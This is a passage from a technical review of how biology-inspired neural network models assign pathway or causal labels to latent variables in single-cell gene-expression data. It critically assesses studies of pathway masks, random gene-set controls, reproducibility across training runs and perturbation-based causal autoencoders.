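A mistake in a gene list can change what a variable represents. In the three-pathway example, suppose the database omits STAT1 from the type I interferon list. Only z₃ can then account for the rise in STAT1 after treatment with interferon-beta. Training can reduce the error by setting z₃ to 2 in treated cells and shrinking w₅ to zero, so that the predicted level of CIITA does not also rise. The variable labelled "interferon-gamma" then separates treated from untreated cells, although nobody added interferon-gamma.

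Something similar can happen when the lists are correct but overlap. *PAUSE* (Janizek, Spiro and colleagues, 2023) examined a model of blood cells treated with interferon-beta. When pathways were ranked by how well their variables distinguished treated from untreated cells, interferon-gamma signalling was among the top ten. The two interferons regulate some of the same genes. The paper's own method instead ranks pathways by how much they reduce the reconstruction error, and it placed interferon-gamma lower. This ranking is more helpful here, but a pathway can explain a lot of variation without being the one the experimenters changed.

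Two variables with the same label can mean different things. Janizek and colleagues studied a model that gives each pathway several variables and trained it on a T-cell line. Two of its four variables for T-cell receptor signalling had a correlation of only 0.11. Both depended mainly on the genes PTPRC and PTPN22, but one rose with PTPRC and fell with PTPN22, while the other fell with both. Only the second separated cells with stimulated receptors from unstimulated cells (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, against 0.34 for the first).

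Named variables can also reflect which laboratory produced the data. Janizek and colleagues trained the same type of model on brain samples from several Alzheimer's studies, and its pathway variables separated the samples mainly by study. Giving the model each sample's study as an extra input reduced this, because the model could then account for differences between studies without using the pathway variables.

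The corrected model ranked a variable for oxidative phosphorylation, the main way cells make energy, as the most important. Four of its top 20 genes encode parts of complex I, a group of proteins that starts this process. The team reduced the activity of 13 corresponding genes in worms that produce the human protein amyloid-beta, and in every case the worms took longer to become paralysed. This is interventional evidence about complex I, but it is weaker evidence about the model, which ranked pathways by the variation they explained and did not predict whether blocking complex I would help or harm. Silencing genes from lower-ranked pathways in the same worms would show whether the ranking was informative.

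A pathway's gene list may also be missing. When Lotfollahi and colleagues removed the five pathways that responded most to interferon and retrained expiMap, the model wrongly mixed treated cells with untreated ones. Anyone using that embedding would have missed a strong response that was clear in the gene counts.

One remedy is to add a few free variables, which have no assigned pathway. In another test, the team removed the general interferon pathways and gave expiMap three free variables when it added the new cells. One of these variables learned the interferon response. Free variables also recovered interferon genes when Janizek and colleagues removed the interferon pathways, but did not recover the control, a cell-division pathway that was irrelevant to the experiment. Free variables can therefore pick up a strong missing signal, but researchers have to name them afterwards, as they do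 with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### Random gene sets and repeated training

If curated pathways help a model because they are biologically correct, replacing them with random gene sets should make it worse. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues tested this in *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) on 15 published models, most of which predict outcomes such as survival or cancer type. They shuffled the links between genes and pathways while keeping the number of connections the same, and ran each version 20 times. The random versions did at least as well in every model and significantly better in three. These models seem to benefit from having few connections, regardless of which genes are connected.

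Models with random pathways also found plausible disease genes. In DeepKEGG, a cancer model, 21 of the 100 most important features were known tumour genes when the model used real pathways, compared with 20 when it used random ones. So neither good predictions nor a plausible list of genes shows that the pathway labels are right.

These results do not apply directly to expiMap or Ontix, which learn to reconstruct gene activity. But the same control would be useful there, because a random list can easily include some of the genes involved in a strong response. If 5% of genes respond to a treatment, a random list of 60 genes will contain three of them on average, and at least one 95% of the time. Training can give those genes large weights, and the variable may then separate treated from untreated cells whatever it is called. A fair test would be whether the real interferon variable separates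 them better than variables built from many random lists of the same size.

Another check is to train the same network repeatedly on the same data. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) did this and found that the apparent importance of pathways varied with the random starting weights. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which have no real relationship to any pathway, and some pathways still received high scores because of their position in the network.

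Joas and colleagues trained Ontix five times for each setting, with new starting weights and a new split of the data, and correlated each variable with its counterpart in the other runs. They describe the agreement as "highly nonuniform". Variables for large chromosomes agreed better than those for small ones, which suggests that a variable needs enough genes to be learned consistently. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered most. Variables were more reproducible at learning rates lower than those that gave the best reconstruction, so tuning a model for reconstruction can make its named variables less reproducible.

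A mask therefore removes much of the freedom to rotate an embedding's axes, but some ambiguity remains. Researchers should report the agreement for each variable they interpret, since the average over all 29 could be high even if a few change completely.

### Learning variables from perturbations

Pathway lists supply names, but they do not tell a model what happens when someone changes a cell. Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, used data from perturbation experiments to choose the axes. In their model, sVAE+, each perturbation a has a switch γ for each hidden variable i:

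zᵢ ~ Normal(μᵢₐ, 1) if γᵢₐ = 1, and zᵢ ~ Normal(0, 1) if γᵢₐ = 0.

A perturbation shifts the average of a variable only if its switch is on. The model starts by assuming that most switches are off, which favors axes on which each perturbation changes few variables. The same criterion picked out the interferon axis in the earlier example of a drug that affects only the interferon response. A neural network then converts z into expected gene activity, adjusting for how many RNA molecules the sequencer captured from the cell.

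The switches are easier to interpret than ordinary coordinates. If silencing any one of ten genes turns on the same switch, those genes probably act on the same process, even if nobody has named it.

Lopez and colleagues first tested sVAE+ on simulated cells with 15 hidden variables and 100 perturbations. They found the best one-to-one matching between learned and true variables and averaged the correlations of the matched pairs. They also measured how well weighted sums of the learned variables reproduced the true ones. The table compares sVAE+ with three other autoencoders: a plain one, one that uses the perturbation labels without assuming sparsity (iVAE), and an earlier sparse one (sVAE).

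| Model | Average correlation of matched variables | Variance explained by weighted sums |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| iVAE | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| sVAE | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| sVAE+ | 0.88 | 0.86 |

As identifiability theory predicts, all four models recovered roughly the space spanned by the true variables, but only the sparse models came close to recovering the individual variables. The simulation favoured the sparse models because its perturbations affected few variables, as those models assume. Even so, only about half of the links that sVAE+ reported between perturbations and variables were correct.

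A perturbation may first change one process in a real cell, but experimenters usually measure gene activity hours or days later, when feedback may have changed many others. Lopez and colleagues found that each real perturbation affected several variables in their model. They suggest that measuring at several times could help separate the initial effect from its consequences.

### Scoring variables that nobody can observe

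Lopez and colleagues did not have the true variables, so they scored sVAE+ indirectly. They held out 30 perturbations from a gene-activation experiment in K562 cells, froze the decoder, and fitted only the shift in z for each new perturbation. They then measured how improbable the new cells were under the model. sVAE+ scored 775.3 and the plain autoencoder scored 776.3, where lower is better. The gap is several times the variation between training runs but only about 0.1% of the score.

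More importantly, this score cannot show whether the axes are right. For the held-out perturbations, the team dropped the preference for few changes and gave every variable the same variance. Rotating z and adjusting the decoder to match would therefore leave the probability of the cells unchanged. The result supports the claim that sVAE+ learned a slightly better space, but not the stronger claim that each variable corresponds to a biological process.

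Another indirect test is to predict the effects of combined perturbations. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* introduced Discrepancy-VAE, a model that also learns causal links between its hidden variables. Zhang and colleagues trained it on cells from the same experiment, each with one of 105 genes activated, then used it to predict the effects of activating 112 pairs of genes. Its predictions of average gene activity had an R² of 0.98 across all genes, but a prediction of no change would also score highly because some genes are far more active than others in every cell. The R² of 0.88 on the 20 genes that changed most is more informative.

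Under their theory's assumptions, even unlimited data can't determine the value of each variable in a cell. If z₁ drives z₂, for example, replacing z₂ with z₁ + z₂ gives another model that fits all the data equally well. Unlimited data can determine which perturbations share a target and which variables drive which. The causal graph is therefore the useful output, and it would be a mistake to read a single coordinate as a cell's state.

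The team obtained a graph by reducing the number of variables until the model sorted the 105 genes into seven groups, training it several times, and keeping the graph with the fewest arrows. This graph included links from DUSP9 to MAPK1 and ETS2 that the original experimenters had supported. A few familiar links are weak evidence without a count of the wrong ones or a comparison with rewired graphs, like the comparison used to test attribution. The method also excludes feedback loops by design.

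### Causal models against foundation models

Jiang and colleagues compared both kinds of model on this gene-activation data. They argue that most of the variation between cells is unrelated to the perturbation, so a foundation model trained to represent cells in general may make the perturbation's small effect hard to detect. In support, they report that linear probes trained to identify each cell's perturbation did worse on embeddings from Geneformer, UCE and scFoundation than on PCA of the raw data.

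Their model, PerturbedVAE, separates variables that respond to a perturbation from those that don't, as their theorem does. It uses a training penalty to make the unresponsive variables match in perturbed and control cells. PerturbedVAE did well on the same probe, but the comparison may be unfair because the part of its encoder that computes the responsive variables receives the perturbation label as input.

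Predicting unseen pairs is a better comparison. PerturbedVAE had an error of 0.447, compared with 0.498 for STATE, 0.563 for UCE and 0.613 for Geneformer. But a simple nearest-neighbour method had an error of 0.489, lower than any of the foundation models. In a separate comparison, the additive baseline had a slightly lower error than PerturbedVAE (0.442 against 0.449). Jiang and colleagues reply that genes do not always combine additively and that PerturbedVAE has a much higher R² across individual cells. But on the same pooled data, the model with the lower squared error always has the higher R², so the difference in R² must come from how they calculated or averaged it.

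Jiang and colleagues also compared PerturbedVAE with earlier causal models, using Zhang and colleagues' set-up, and PerturbedVAE performed best. The next best was SAMS-VAE, which adds a sparse effect for each perturbation to the cell's existing state (Bereket and Karaletsos, 2023, *Modelling Cellular Perturbations with the Sparse Additive Mechanism Shift Variational Autoencoder*). With 105 variables, its error on pairs was 0.463, compared with 0.566 for sVAE+ and 0.608 for Discrepancy-VAE.

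Reducing the number of variables from 105 to ten barely changed the error, which stayed at 0.566 for sVAE+ and was 0.461 for SAMS-VAE. If a model predicts as well with ten causal variables as with 105, we cannot infer from its accuracy how many causal variables a cell has, or that any particular one exists. Bereket and Karaletsos report that SAMS-VAE's variables correlate strongly with known mechanisms, but such correlations have the same weakness here as for other embeddings.

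### Mechanisms drawn from estimated networks

Maruhashi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining hidden mechanisms*, start from networks of genes instead of individual cells. Their method, TRIP, takes a separate regulatory network for each of 762 cancer cell lines and looks for a few mechanisms that explain how the networks differ. If W holds the strength of each regulator's effect on each target, TRIP computes

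U = CᵀWD,

where D combines the regulators into a few groups and C does the same for the targets. With one group of 50 regulators and one of 200 targets, U is a single number that summarises 10,000 possible links. Training chooses the groups so that U can reconstruct W and also predict a score for the epithelial–mesenchymal transition (EMT), in which cancer cells become more mobile and invasive.

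TRIP predicted the EMT score much better than a method that chose the groups only for reconstruction. In a simulation, it also recovered a two-dimensional spiral hidden among 100 noisy dimensions, provided the researchers balanced the two training goals well. But the cancer result is partly circular, because the method that produced the networks let the strength of each link vary with the EMT score, so the networks already contained information about the score.

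TRIP's mechanisms also can't be more causal than the networks it receives. Those networks came from measurements of undisturbed cell lines, which generally don't show the direction of cause. Maruhashi and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the networks carry over into the mechanisms, and that they assume linear effects and perpendicular mechanisms for convenience. Rotating the groups and U together leaves the reconstructed network unchanged, so the list of top genes for each axis depends partly on which rotation the researchers choose to show. TRIP is best seen as a way to summarise many large networks and suggest links to test.

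### What tissues and patients would need

Pathway variables are easier to obtain for patients than causal ones, because they require only gene measurements and a database listing the genes in each pathway. But a tumour sample contains many cell types. If immune cells make up 10% of one tumour and 30% of another, a variable for an immune pathway will be higher in the second, even if every immune cell behaves the same way in both. Researchers would have to measure the mix of cells, or sequence cells individually, before treating the variable as a measure of pathway activity. Tissue images have no equivalent of the gene lists, so someone would first have to define which visible structures each variable may affect.

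Learning causal variables would require far more interventions than most patient data contain. A randomised trial of one drug provides one intervention, while the theory behind Discrepancy-VAE requires at least one for each hidden variable. Health records cover many more treatments, but doctors choose them based on the patient's condition, so treated and untreated patients differ before treatment begins.

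Sequencing destroys a cell, so the same cell can't be measured before and after treatment, but doctors can take biopsies from the same patient at both times, as in the 42 patients in Zhou and colleagues' macrophage study. If treatments were randomly assigned and an untreated group were included to account for changes over time, these paired biopsies could show which variables a drug shifts. Laboratory-grown tissue, like the heart tissue in which Theodoris and colleagues knocked out GSN and PLN, would allow many more interventions. Researchers could use it to learn the variables, then check in a trial whether a drug shifts the same ones in patients.
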